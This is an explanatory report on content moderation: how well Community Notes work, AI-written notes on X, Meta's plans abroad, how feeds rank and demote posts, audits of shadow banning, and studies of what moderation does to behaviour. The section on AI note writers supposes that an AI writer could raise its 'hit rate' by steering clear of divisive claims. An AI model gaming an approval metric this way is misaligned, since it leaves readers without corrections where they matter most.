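The best evidence on resharing comes from tracking posts on X before and after they received a note. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compares each post with a weighted combination of similar posts without a note, a method called synthetic controls. Miller and colleagues summarize the result as a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared. They also cite a study by Chuai and colleagues that found a 62% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and 103% higher odds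 that the author would delete the post.

*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), however, points out that Chuai's team first reported a 61% reduction but found no effect on engagement with misinformation in a more recent analysis. One possible explanation is that most sharing is over by the time a note appears, so even a strong reduction in later sharing makes little difference to the total.

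If a note appears after 80% of a post's reposts would normally have happened, cutting the remaining 20% by 46% prevents only about 9% of all reposts. If the note appears after 20%, the same 46% cut prevents about 37%. The synthetic-control study also found signs that a late note can draw new attention to a stale post.

Notes seem to persuade people who read them. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* reviews an experiment in which participants identified misleading posts more accurately when they saw a note. Whatever their politics, participants also trusted notes more than flags that said only that fact-checkers or other users had checked the post. The flags gave no reasons, so the notes' advantage may come from the explanation rather than from who wrote it. A professional fact-check that explained its verdict might work just as well.

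### Notes written by AI

X has tried to solve the shortage of notes by letting software write them. Since September 2025, anyone can apply to run an AI writer, and human contributors rate its notes the same way they rate notes written by people. By September 2026, the number of notes X showed each day had risen by 86%.

In June 2026, notes from X's own Community Writer made up 52% of all the notes X showed but received only 22% of all ratings, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at the company. The system drafts several notes with two versions of the language model Grok, uses other models to reject weak drafts, and deletes a note if its early ratings are poor.

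X limits how much an AI writer can publish, based on a "hit rate":

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all rated notes

A writer with 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 still undecided has a hit rate of 10% and may publish 50 notes a day. With a hit rate of 20%, the limit rises to 500. Tying the limit to the hit rate discourages careless notes, but it rewards approval rather than accuracy. A writer can raise its hit rate by avoiding divisive claims, where a correction might matter most.

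Miller and colleagues say that AI writers complement human ones. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. But when the Community Writer, an AI, and other writers submitted notes on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. Some people may have seen its note and decided not to write their own, so the 42% probably includes posts that a person would otherwise have covered.

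In an outside test, Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes that their AI system published between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, which seems to contradict the AI notes' better ratings.

The difference may come from timing. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The algorithm's penalty then kept their scores down. When Li and Bakker used only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher on average than the human notes, 0.21 against 0.18. The difference in how many would have been shown was not statistically significant.

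### The Oversight Board and Meta's plans abroad

In November 2025, the Oversight Board accepted Meta's request for advice on which countries to leave out if the company introduced Community Notes outside the United States. The Board published its answer, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, in March 2026. It neither supported nor opposed expansion as such.

The Board advised Meta not to introduce notes during crises or protracted conflicts. It also advised against introducing them initially in countries with a history of large disinformation networks, which could coordinate accounts to get misleading notes published. In countries with repressive governments, the Board said, Meta should wait until it can show that it protects contributors' identities. The Board also had "serious doubts" about whether the system could deal with misinformation linked to harm, because of delays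 and the small number of published notes.

Meta replied in June that it was implementing the Board's main recommendation "in part" and intended to update the Board on any criteria it considered, according to its *Community Notes PAO*. In September, it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Mexico, Colombia and Venezuela. Contributors can sign up, but the public will not see notes during the test. Fact-checking continues, and the Buenos Aires Times (2026) reported that Meta had given no date for ending it.

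The Oversight Board published its *Statement on Meta’s Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026) a day later. The Board's co-chairs said that some of the risk factors they had warned about "certainly exist" in these countries, and that they had not yet received Meta's criteria. They also urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. Meta had told them that the two programmes served different purposes, but it says on its page that it will move away from fact-checking in these countries when it fully launches notes.

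### Should platforms judge truth at all?

Meta says that it should not be an "arbiter of truth". A company with billions of users would have great power over public debate if it could decide which claims are true, and its mistakes would be hard to correct. But Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, which requires it to decide that some claims are false. The practical question is how far this power should extend beyond the most dangerous cases.

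Critics of fact-checking also call it censorship. In reply, *Public comment by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network on third-party fact-checking* (2025) points out that Meta's programme labels content and, with limited exceptions, does not remove it. Cazzamatta's *From moderation to chaos* studied 2,053 fact-checks from eight European and Latin American countries and found that the content later disappeared in only about 30% of cases. Fact-checkers never had the authority to remove it. These points answer the charge that fact-checkers delete speech, but not the complaint that their ratings reduce how many people see it. Labelling content without demoting it would avoid that complaint but would let false claims spread further.

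Supporters of fact-checking argue that a platform cannot be neutral because its ranking system already decides what people see. In their view, a company that knows a claim is false and still recommends it shares responsibility for its spread. Critics reply that ranking posts by what interests people requires no judgment about truth, while a wrong judgment can make an accurate report harder to find. That risk is greatest for breaking news and unsettled science, and much smaller for an old photo presented as new.

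Community Notes leaves the verdict to users, which seems to spare the company from having to judge posts itself. Mündges objects that this lets partisans block corrections they dislike, even when the facts are clear. A professional fact-checker can publish such a correction without anyone's consent, but the people who most need to read it may never trust the fact-checker.

Notes also depend on professional fact-checking. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that notes on previously documented falsehoods are twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. If Meta stops paying fact-checkers and they publish less, the volunteers who replace them will have fewer sources to cite.

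## How is a post made less visible, and can anyone outside tell?

Most large platforms use a ranking system to order each user's feed. A platform can make a post less visible by ranking it lower or leaving it out of the feed. The author may notice only a fall in views, which could have many other causes.

### How a feed is ranked

When a user opens the app, the ranking system collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It predicts how this user would react to each one and combines the predictions into a score. X (2026) gives the formula for its For You feed in a description of its published code:

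final score = Σ (weight_i × P(action_i))

P(action_i) is the predicted probability that the user will take a particular action, such as liking, replying to or reposting the post. The weight determines how much that action counts. Blocking or muting the author and reporting the post have negative weights. The description does not include the weights' values.

Suppose a like has a weight of 10, a reply 40 and a report −200. If a user has a 50% chance of liking a post, a 20% chance of replying and a 1.5% chance of reporting it, the post's score is 5 + 8 − 3 = 10. For a user who is just as likely to like it or reply but has a 4% chance of reporting it, the score is 5 + 8 − 8 = 5. The second user will probably see the post further down, although nobody at the platform has made a decision about it.

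X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates. The system then sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones, so a post's place in the feed depends on the other posts' scores as well as its own.

### Four ways to reduce reach

A simple way to demote a post is to multiply its score by a factor below one. If a post scores 10 and the other posts score 8, 7, 6 and 4, halving its score to 5 moves it from first to fourth. But if the only other posts score 4 and 3, it stays first. The table shows the effect of other factors.

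| Factor | New score | Place against 8, 7, 6 and 4 | Place against 4 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | First | First |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | Second | First |
| 0.5 | 5 | Fourth | First |
| 0.35 | 3.5 | Fifth | Second |

In general, multiplying a post's score s by a factor m moves it below every other post that scores between m × s and s. If 1,000 people open each feed, and all of them see the first post but only 350 scroll as far as the fourth, a post whose score is halved loses 650 views in the busy feed, where it drops from first to fourth, and none in the quiet one, where it stays first. If the busy feed has room for only three posts, the post loses all 1,000 views. Even if Meta published the percentage by which it demotes fact-checked posts, outsiders could not work out how many views those posts lose.

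Twitter's ranking code from 2023 contained a multiplier that worked in the other direction. It could double the scores of paying users' posts among people who did not follow them and quadruple them among people who did, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*

A platform can also bar a post from recommendations, whatever its score. How many views the post loses depends on where its views come from. A newspaper that gets 20% of its views from recommendations would lose 2,000 of 10,000 views, while a newcomer who gets 90% of their views that way would lose 9,000.

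Hiding a post behind a click keeps its place in the feed but adds a step before people can see it. X does this with replies it considers potentially abusive or low-quality.

Limiting resharing works more slowly, but the effect can be large. If each view leads on average to r further views through resharing, and r is below one, then v initial views lead to this total:

total views = v / (1 − r)

If each view leads to an average of 0.8 more, 1,000 initial views grow to a total of 5,000. Cutting that average by a quarter, to 0.6, halves the total to 2,500. In 2020 WhatsApp limited onward sharing in this way by letting users forward a much-forwarded message to only one chat at a time.

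### Why platforms demote posts that break no rule

Mark Zuckerberg explained Facebook's reasons for making some posts less visible in a November 2018 note, which Facebook (2020) sent to Dutch officials for a working group on misinformation. According to the note, people engage more with posts that come close to breaking a rule, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. Zuckerberg wrote that moving the line between allowed and banned posts would not help, because the pattern seemed to exist wherever the company drew it. His solution was to show posts to fewer people the closer they came to the line, so that authors would gain nothing by being provocative.

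Whether this works depends on the size of the penalty and how reliably the classifier detects borderline posts. If a mild version of a post would score 6 and a provocative version 10, a factor of 0.8 lowers the provocative version only to 8, which is still higher than the mild one. A factor of 0.5 lowers it to 5, but only if the classifier detects it. If the classifier detects half of such posts, their average score is 7.5, still above 6. It has to detect more than 80% of them before the mild version scores higher on average.

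The note cites the company's own research but gives no figures for the pattern. It also assumes a ranking system that rewards engagement. If people react strongly to posts they dislike, a platform could instead give those reactions less weight, which would not require a classifier for borderline content.

The communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who wrote the main analysis of demotion, calls the practice "reduction". *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) argues that public debate has focused overwhelmingly on removal while reduction has become common. A companion article, *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, explains that a reduced post remains available to anyone who looks for it directly, but the platform limits how it circulates. The Reynolds Journalism Institute quotes Gillespie's warning that this influences "what society is likely to attend to, take seriously, struggle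 with, and value".

Wrongly demoting a post does less damage than wrongly removing it. That is a good reason to prefer demotion in doubtful cases, but it also makes it easier for a platform to act on weak evidence. In the earlier example of a classifier with two thresholds, 1,359 posts scored between the thresholds, and 959 of them broke no rule. A platform that demoted all 1,359 would be wrong about seven in ten, and most of the authors would have no way of noticing.

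### Written rules at Meta

Meta demotes some content for everyone and some only for certain users, according to its *Types of Content We Demote* (2025). For example, it makes borderline content, such as profanity, gory images and borderline hate speech, less visible only to people who prefer not to see it.

The posts that Meta demotes for everyone include those its systems predict break a rule, although nobody has confirmed it. Meta's *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards* lists hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence among the subjects. If Meta confirms the violation, it removes the post. The strength of a demotion can depend on the system's confidence and the author's previous violations. Varying the strength by confidence would be difficult with a model whose scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1.

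Meta has considerably shortened the list of content it demotes. *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025) records that the company stopped demoting borderline vaccine content in June 2023. In July 2025 it removed 14 guidelines, including those on sensational health claims, suspiciously viral posts and content from repeat violators.

A shorter list of guidelines does not necessarily mean that Meta demotes fewer posts. When Meta dropped its guideline on borderline content in October 2023, it said it now handled such posts through personalised ranking. It gave the same reason for one of the 14 guidelines it removed in 2025, the one on comments that people were likely to report or hide. It gave no reason for the other 13. Meta still states on its general page, updated the same day, that an author's previous violations can affect a post's reach.

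### Written rules and published code at X

X reserves more discretion to limit posts. In *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited*, the company says it does not limit content because of a person's views. It lists many other reasons why people may not see a post, including rule violations, other users' blocks, experiments, technical faults and "low quality", which it does not define.

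X calls its policy of restricting posts instead of removing them "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach". In Twitter's *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach* (2023), the company presented an update to this policy as a step towards transparency.

Restrictions can also apply to a whole account. Fortune (2023) described a planned notice for accounts that may contain sensitive media, such as nudity or hateful symbols. According to the notice, X might exclude these accounts' posts from both the For You and the Following timelines. Exclusion from the Following timeline is harsher because it affects people who chose to follow the account.

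X has weakened some of its written commitments. In its policy on elections and other civic processes, X used to say it would label violating posts and restrict their reach. The current version instead presents Community Notes as the main transparency tool, according to Open Terms Archive's *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy*.

X also publishes code for its ranking system. It released a new version in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The May 2026 version includes classifiers for spam and policy enforcement, and a small trained model that outsiders can run. A final visibility filter removes spam, violence and gore from the ranked posts.

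An outsider can learn from this where in the process X can filter a post, but would need the company's records to find out whether X filtered a particular one. The small model is also no substitute for the one X uses, and nobody outside can recalculate a user's feed without the weights and that user's history.

### YouTube and TikTok

Rogers (2025), in *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms*, traces the term "borderline content" to YouTube, which used it for posts close to breaking its hate speech policy. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less borderline content and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those claiming the earth is flat. People could still find these videos through search or their subscriptions.

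TikTok's rules distinguish between videos it removes and videos it leaves up but makes ineligible for the For You feed. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) reports that this feed supplies most of the views on TikTok. A typical video excluded from it therefore loses far more of its audience than a newspaper with loyal subscribers would lose if it were excluded from recommendations.

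### Labels on Bluesky

Bluesky separates the judgement about a post from the decision to hide it. Since 2024, anyone has been able to run a labelling service, which attaches labels such as "rude" or "spider" to posts or accounts. Users choose which services to subscribe to and decide, for each label, whether the app hides the post, covers it with a warning or shows it normally.

If a service labels a photo of a tarantula "spider", a user with a phobia can hide it while a biologist who subscribes to the same service still sees it. The labels are public, and each shows which service attached it and when. Outsiders can therefore check whether a post has a label, but not whether a platform has applied a hidden multiplier to it.

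The system has limits. Bluesky's own moderation service applies to everyone who uses the official app, and the company can take posts down. Users can also choose feeds made by other people, who can rank posts however they like without labeling them. Labels also help only if someone attaches them, and Bluesky's own moderation missed most of the violations in the random sample described earlier.

### Why a fall in views proves little

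On early web forums, a "shadow ban" hid a user's posts from everyone except that user. People now also use the term for undisclosed demotion or exclusion from search. Friedmann (2026), in *Great Disappearance Acts*, defines shadow banning as intentionally reducing the visibility of posts through algorithmic moderation, which could cover most of the measures described above. A company that uses the original meaning can truthfully deny shadow banning while secretly demoting posts.

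In a representative US survey cited by Ibrahim and Girmay, users who concluded that they had been shadow banned most often did so from a drop in engagement (44%), followed by checking their visibility from a second account (42%).

A drop in engagement can have causes other than demotion by the platform. The post that scored 10 came first against other posts scoring 8, 7, 6 and 4. If other posts score 15, 12 and 11 the next day, it comes fourth with the same score, which is also where it ranked after the platform halved its score. X also lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author to keep feeds varied, so someone who starts posting ten times a day may get fewer views per post. People may also have lost interest.

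Looking for a post from a second account gives better evidence of complete exclusion, such as its removal from everyone's search results. One study cited by Ibrahim and Girmay repeatedly ran checks of this sort on about 25,000 US Twitter accounts and found that shadow bans were rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots. But a second account cannot show that a post has dropped from first to fourth in someone else's personalised feed.

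In another method, described by Rogers, researchers record a post's rank at regular intervals and look for sudden changes. This avoids relying on likes and shares, which reflect both what users want and what the platform shows them. The method works best when different people see much the same ranking. Even then, a post's rank can fall because better posts have arrived.

### An audit of political videos on TikTok

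In July 2026 Ibrahim and Girmay published an audit of claims that TikTok suppresses one side of political disputes. They chose 67 accounts on opposing sides of three topics: US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Every hour from 3 to 28 April, they recorded the public view and reaction counts of the accounts' recent videos. This produced 556,946 observations of 2,753 videos.

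The researchers used a vote among three language models to decide which videos were about one of the topics. They assigned each video the political side of the account that posted it instead of judging videos individually, and fixed their analysis plan before running the tests. They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

Treating each hourly count as a separate observation produced an apparently overwhelming difference in reach. For Israel and Palestine, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The gap disappeared when each account was reduced to a single value.

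| | Trump | Israel/Palestine |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts on each side | 17 and 14 | 13 and 12 |
| Gap in reach (δ) | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.34 to 0.49 | −0.41 to 0.51 |
| Probability of such a gap by chance | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The measure δ pairs every account on one side with every account on the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first side's account has greater reach, minus the share in which the second side's does. A δ of 0.06 means the pro-Israel account had greater reach in about 53% of pairs and the pro-Palestine account in about 47%. Only 11 accounts posted about immigration enforcement, too few to support a conclusion.

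### Where counting views goes wrong

The enormous difference between the two analyses comes mainly from counting the same videos again and again. A video with 50,000 views at noon will have about 50,000 at one o'clock, so the second count adds almost no information. Statisticians express this as a design effect, where m is the number of observations per video and ρ is the correlation between them:

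design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The audit's 173,050 observations came from only a few dozen accounts and covered 940 videos on the three topics, or about 184 observations per video. Observations of the same video had a correlation of 0.98, so the design effect is about 180, and the full set contains about as much information as 960 independent observations.

To show how misleading it can be to pool hourly counts, Ibrahim and Girmay randomly assigned the accounts to sides 3,000 times, so there was no real difference to find. A sound test should still find a difference about 5% of the time. The account-level test found one in 4% of cases, and the test that pooled all the hourly counts found one in 95%.

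The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The median pro-Palestine account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel account, but in this group, accounts with more followers did not get noticeably more views. If two accounts with that difference in followers each get 100,000 views, the larger one gets 72% fewer views per follower, so it looks suppressed even though the accounts differ only in size. Pro-Palestine accounts also posted mostly in Arabic. The researchers usually began tracking their videos within an hour of posting, compared with 128 hours for pro-Israel videos.

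The audit is convincing about the flaws in pooled comparisons but less convincing about TikTok. Its confidence interval for Israel and Palestine extends to 0.51, at which the pro-Israel account would have greater reach in three out of four pairs. Researchers often call 0.33 a medium effect and 0.474 a large one, so the interval does not support the abstract's claim that the analysis rules out moderate-to-large differences in reach. With so few accounts, the test would also have missed a true gap of 0.5 about a third of the time.

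The design also compares one side with the other, so it would not detect demotion if TikTok applied it equally to political videos on both sides. Because the results are averaged over accounts, they cannot show whether TikTok demoted a particular video.

The audit did find that anti-Trump and pro-Palestine videos received more likes, shares and saves per view than those on the other side. Ibrahim and Girmay think enthusiastic audiences explain this better than suppression does, but they acknowledge that the finding does not rule out suppression. Suppression can raise a video's engagement rate if it mainly removes viewers who rarely react. If 1,000 fans react to a video 20% of the time and 9,000 strangers 2% of the time, the overall rate is 3.8%. If the platform then cuts the strangers to 1,000, the rate rises to 11%.

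### Audits that are hard to repeat

Other researchers use automated accounts to see what TikTok recommends. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat two such studies of how feeds adapt to a user's location and behaviour. It took them about nine person-months. One study's code was incomplete, and the link to the other study's code no longer worked. TikTok's web pages had changed, about a quarter of the videos were now advertisements, and TikTok banned 20 of the automated accounts during or after the audit.

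The earlier studies found that following an account influenced TikTok's recommendations most, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos for longer had the most influence. But when they requested their test accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because TikTok did not register those actions when they were made through its website. The weaker effect of following may therefore be due to a technical fault in the test rather than a change in the recommendations.

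How important location looked also depended on how the researchers measured similarity between feeds. When they calculated what share of the hashtags on a pair of videos appeared on both, the feeds of users in different countries had very little in common. When a single matching hashtag was enough to count two videos as similar, the similarity between most of those feeds rose to around 65%, compared with 80% to 90% for users in the same country.

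These experiments studied personalisation, not demotion, but they also show that checking from a second account proves little about whether a post has been demoted. Two automated accounts with the same settings and behaviour, running at the same time, had feeds that were only 10% similar by the stricter measure. If a video is missing from a friend's feed, the most likely explanation is that any two feeds have few videos in common.

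### What would settle a claim of demotion

The data needed depend on the claim:

| Claim | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|
| The platform demoted this video | The platform's log for the video, with any penalty or filter, the time and the reason |
| Demotion costs such videos 40% of their views | An experiment that exempts a random share of them from demotion |
| The platform demotes one side more than the other | Logs for comparable accounts on both sides, and independent judgements of which posts broke a rule |

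The third claim needs those judgements because one side may break the rules more often. A platform that demotes 200 posts from one side and 100 from the other could be treating both alike if the first side broke the rules twice as often. In that case, demoting equal numbers from each side could be biased.

Random assignment avoids most of the problems in the TikTok audit because the groups then differ in size, language and audience only by chance. Twitter once kept a random group of users out of its ranking system, so researchers could compare ranked and unranked feeds. Ibrahim and Girmay report that the researchers found ranking amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries. They found no significant link between an individual politician's party and amplification, so even with random assignment the result depended on whether they compared groups or individuals.

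Outsiders rarely get such data. EU law requires platforms to tell users about demotions, but Rogers notes that entries in the EU's public register do not refer to the posts concerned, so nobody can match the two. The studies in Rogers's book also could not use the EU's new rules on access to platform data, so they relied on scraping, marketing dashboards and simulated users.

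## Does removing or demoting harmful posts change what people see and do?

Moderation can change how much harmful material people see, how they behave on the platform, and what happens offline, including hostility and violence. These outcomes must be measured separately, because people who see fewer insults may still write just as many. Filtering can greatly reduce exposure, but its effects on behaviour and offline harm are smaller or less certain.

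### Two trials on Nextdoor

Nextdoor members join with their real names and home addresses and talk to others nearby. Grüning and Katsaros report two randomised trials there, each with 100,000 members. In each trial, Nextdoor filtered offensive content for half the members and left it visible for the rest. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data.

In the first trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member reported it and a model predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. Members with the filter saw 12% fewer offensive comments than members without it. The effect was small, probably because many people read a comment before anyone reports it. About one in 50 filtered comments had been up for more than a week.

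In the second trial, which began in November 2023, Perspective scored posts and comments almost as soon as members published them. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments by about 70%.

In both trials, the researchers detected no change in how often members visited, how much they read or how much they wrote. Members with the filter did not write measurably fewer offensive posts or comments either.

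The paper's abstract reports no significant effect on 13 further measures in the second trial, but one did show an effect. The average toxicity of the comments members viewed fell by 4.8% with the filter and by 2.6% without it (p = 0.005). If the 13 measures were independent, the probability of at least one result that strong by chance would be about 6%. But this result has an obvious cause, since hiding toxic comments leaves milder ones. The measure describes what people saw, so it does not contradict the finding that their behaviour stayed the same.

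The filter had little to hide, which makes the lack of a change in behaviour less surprising. Without it, only about one post view in 1,750 was of an offensive post. In a subsample of 40,000 members, 93% had seen no offensive content in the 30 days before the trial, and 69% had not visited Nextdoor at all. The researchers also found no change in use or posting among the 2,828 who had seen some, but with so few people they could detect only much larger effects.

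The published figures imply that the filter changed visits by somewhere between −2.6% and +1.1%, which should reassure a platform that fears losing users. The result for offensive writing is much less precise, because offensive comments were so rare that even a drop of a quarter could have gone unnoticed.

*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) cites a field experiment with different results, in which people who saw less toxic content engaged less with the platform and were less likely to post toxic content themselves.

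### Deletion and hiding on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used Facebook's own thresholds in place of a randomized experiment, because a platform cannot easily leave threats up for a random group of users. One of the three researchers worked at Meta. Their data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million adults in the United States over three months in 2022.

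A Facebook classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so people saw them only if they changed a setting to show all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned their authors.

Two comments that score just below and just above a threshold are nearly alike, but Facebook treats them differently. If their authors then behave differently, the treatment is the likely cause. The threshold does not decide every case, because users can report a low-scoring comment and other systems can spare a high-scoring one. The researchers therefore divided one jump at the threshold by another:

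effect of deletion = change in later violations / change in the probability of deletion

Suppose the probability of deletion rises from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and authors just above it commit 0.06 fewer violations in the following week than authors just below it. Dividing 0.06 by the 0.5 rise in probability gives an estimated effect of 0.12 fewer violations per deletion.

The table shows the main results. A violation here is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted, and a short thread is one with 20 or fewer comments when the comment in question appeared.

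| Outcome | Average just below the deletion threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Later violations in a short thread | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Later comments in a short thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| A first-time offender's violations over 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| A first-time offender's comments over 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |

After 28 days, first-time offenders still had 0.19 fewer violations, but any drop in their commenting was no longer measurable. Deletion seems to have discouraged them from breaking the rule without driving them away. Deletion had no significant effect in longer threads, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one.

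Hiding a comment had no significant effect in any comparison. For first-time offenders, the estimate for the following week ranged from 0.01 fewer violations to 0.03 more, which rules out an effect as large as deletion's.

Facebook's own systems also determined what counted as a later violation, so a user who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have stopped breaking the rules. The results apply only to comments near the two thresholds and to one policy, and the study did not include hate speech.

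### Does it matter that the author knows?

Facebook warns users when it deletes their comments but not when it hides them. Grüning and Katsaros think this is the simplest explanation for why deleting and hiding had different effects. It would also fit their own results, because Nextdoor did not tell users about its filter. They cite a large Twitter trial in which users who were prompted to reconsider an offensive reply sent fewer such replies and posted fewer offensive tweets later.

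The explanation is plausible, but deletion and hiding on Facebook differ in other ways. Deleted comments have higher scores, so their authors may differ from those whose comments Facebook hides. Deletion also carries the threat of a penalty, and repeat offenders were barred from posting for a day. A determined reader can still find a hidden comment and reply to it.

In short threads, deletion reduced violations by participants other than the author by 0.88. The warning doesn't easily explain this drop, since these participants saw no sign that Facebook had deleted anything. They may have behaved better because there was no threat to respond to. The warned author may also have gone quiet, leaving them less to argue with.

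The Facebook study covers only two of four possible combinations:

| | Author told | Author not told |
|---|---|---|
| Comment deleted | Facebook's practice | Not studied |
| Comment hidden | Not studied | Facebook's practice |

A platform could test whether telling users that their comments were hidden makes them break the rules less often. It would take comments it was already going to hide, notify a random half of the users who wrote them, and compare how often the two halves broke the rules afterwards. It could also warn a third group while leaving their comments fully visible, to see whether hiding comments has any additional effect. In the EU, leaving half the users uninformed would conflict with the duty to explain restrictions on visibility, so the platform would have to run this test elsewhere. However, notices also help people who want to evade a classifier find out what it catches.

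### Germany's hate speech law and violence

From January 2018, large platforms could be fined up to €50 million under Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) if they failed to remove hateful content promptly. Platforms could comply with any mix of software and human reviewers, so studies of the law measure the effect of stricter moderation in general, not of automated moderation alone.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues first used Perspective to score the toxicity of tweets containing the word "refugee". After the law took effect, toxicity fell by 19% among the users who had previously been most toxic, relative to other users. Among followers of the far-right party AfD, it fell by about 5%. The smaller figure is probably more reliable, because people chosen for their unusually toxic past tweets tend to look milder later even if nothing else changes. Both figures combine the effects of removal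 and deterrence, because the data include only tweets that were still online.

Far-right activity may have partly changed form. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *New research analyses impact of far-right campaigns in Germany* (2018) describes an analysis of 1.6 million far-right posts, which found that explicitly racist, anti-Muslim and antisemitic posts became less common but coordinated hate campaigns grew from about 90,000 posts a month to about 300,000. The analysis ended in February 2018, soon after the fines began.

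To estimate the law's effect on violence, Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared municipalities by the number of AfD Facebook followers per inhabitant. If online hatred contributes to attacks, the law should have had more effect where more people were exposed to that hatred. They found that anti-refugee incidents fell by 1% for each additional standard deviation of AfD followers per inhabitant. A municipality two standard deviations above the average would therefore have about 2% fewer incidents than it would have had with average exposure.

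They also compared Germany with a weighted combination of 21 other countries whose hate crime figures had followed a similar path before the law. By this method, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than it would otherwise have had. This estimate covers hate crime of every kind, so it can't be compared directly with the 1% figure, which comes from comparing places within Germany and counts only attacks on refugees.

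Attacks had already fallen from their peak during the refugee crisis before the law. The researchers show that municipalities with many AfD followers and those with few had followed similar trends until then, so the easing of the crisis is a less likely explanation. They cannot rule out some other change that affected AfD strongholds from 2018 onwards.

The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, which suggests that moderation made it harder to organise violence. In a long-running German survey, social media users' attitudes towards refugees did not improve relative to those of non-users. The law may therefore have prevented some attacks without making people less hostile.

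It also seems to have increased the number of users on the affected platforms by about 8% relative to other platforms and countries. This is compatible with the experiment in which people engaged less when they saw less toxic content, because a heated argument can hold the attention of people already on a platform while putting others off joining.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues did not measure how much lawful speech the law suppressed, which they say a full assessment would have to include. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) suggest using language models to soften hateful posts instead of removing them, which they think would distort debate less. Rewriting posts this way would also attribute to people words they had not written.

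### Reranking hostile political posts on X

An experiment that *Science* published in 2025 did change attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 US election campaign for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds before they saw them, so the researchers did not need X's cooperation.

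A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it had at least four. Such posts made up nearly 11% of what participants saw, so the researchers had far more to demote than Nextdoor's filter did. Many would not have broken any platform rule.

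The researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three days. Over the next seven, they moved hostile posts down in one experiment and added more of them in the other. Each experiment had its own control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
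| 95% confidence interval for warmth | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Piccardi and colleagues say the change in warmth is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But both confidence intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The researchers measured warmth the day after the experiment ended, when the effects on anger and sadness had already disappeared. They do not know how long the change in warmth lasted.

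About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Reposts, likes and time spent on X did not change significantly.

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that showing posts in chronological order did not affect polarisation. Reordering the whole feed is a less direct test than moving the hostile posts themselves, which may explain the different results.

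### What happened after Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta cut back its proactive scanning, raised its removal thresholds, loosened its hate speech rules and began to rely more on user reports for less severe violations. Around the same time, it started recommending more political content and announced the end of fact-checking in the United States. These changes resemble a natural experiment, but a weak one, because Meta altered many things at once, no comparable group of users kept the old system, and Donald Trump returned to the presidency that month.

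Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that Meta's systems automatically removed 35 million pieces of harmful content in the six months before Meta reduced moderation and 17.2 million in the six months after. Meta estimated that up to a fifth of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes. Even if that rate applied to the whole earlier period, avoiding every mistake would explain only 7 million of the 17.8 million fewer removals. Unless users posted fewer violations, the rest must have been posts that the new rules allow or violations that stayed up.

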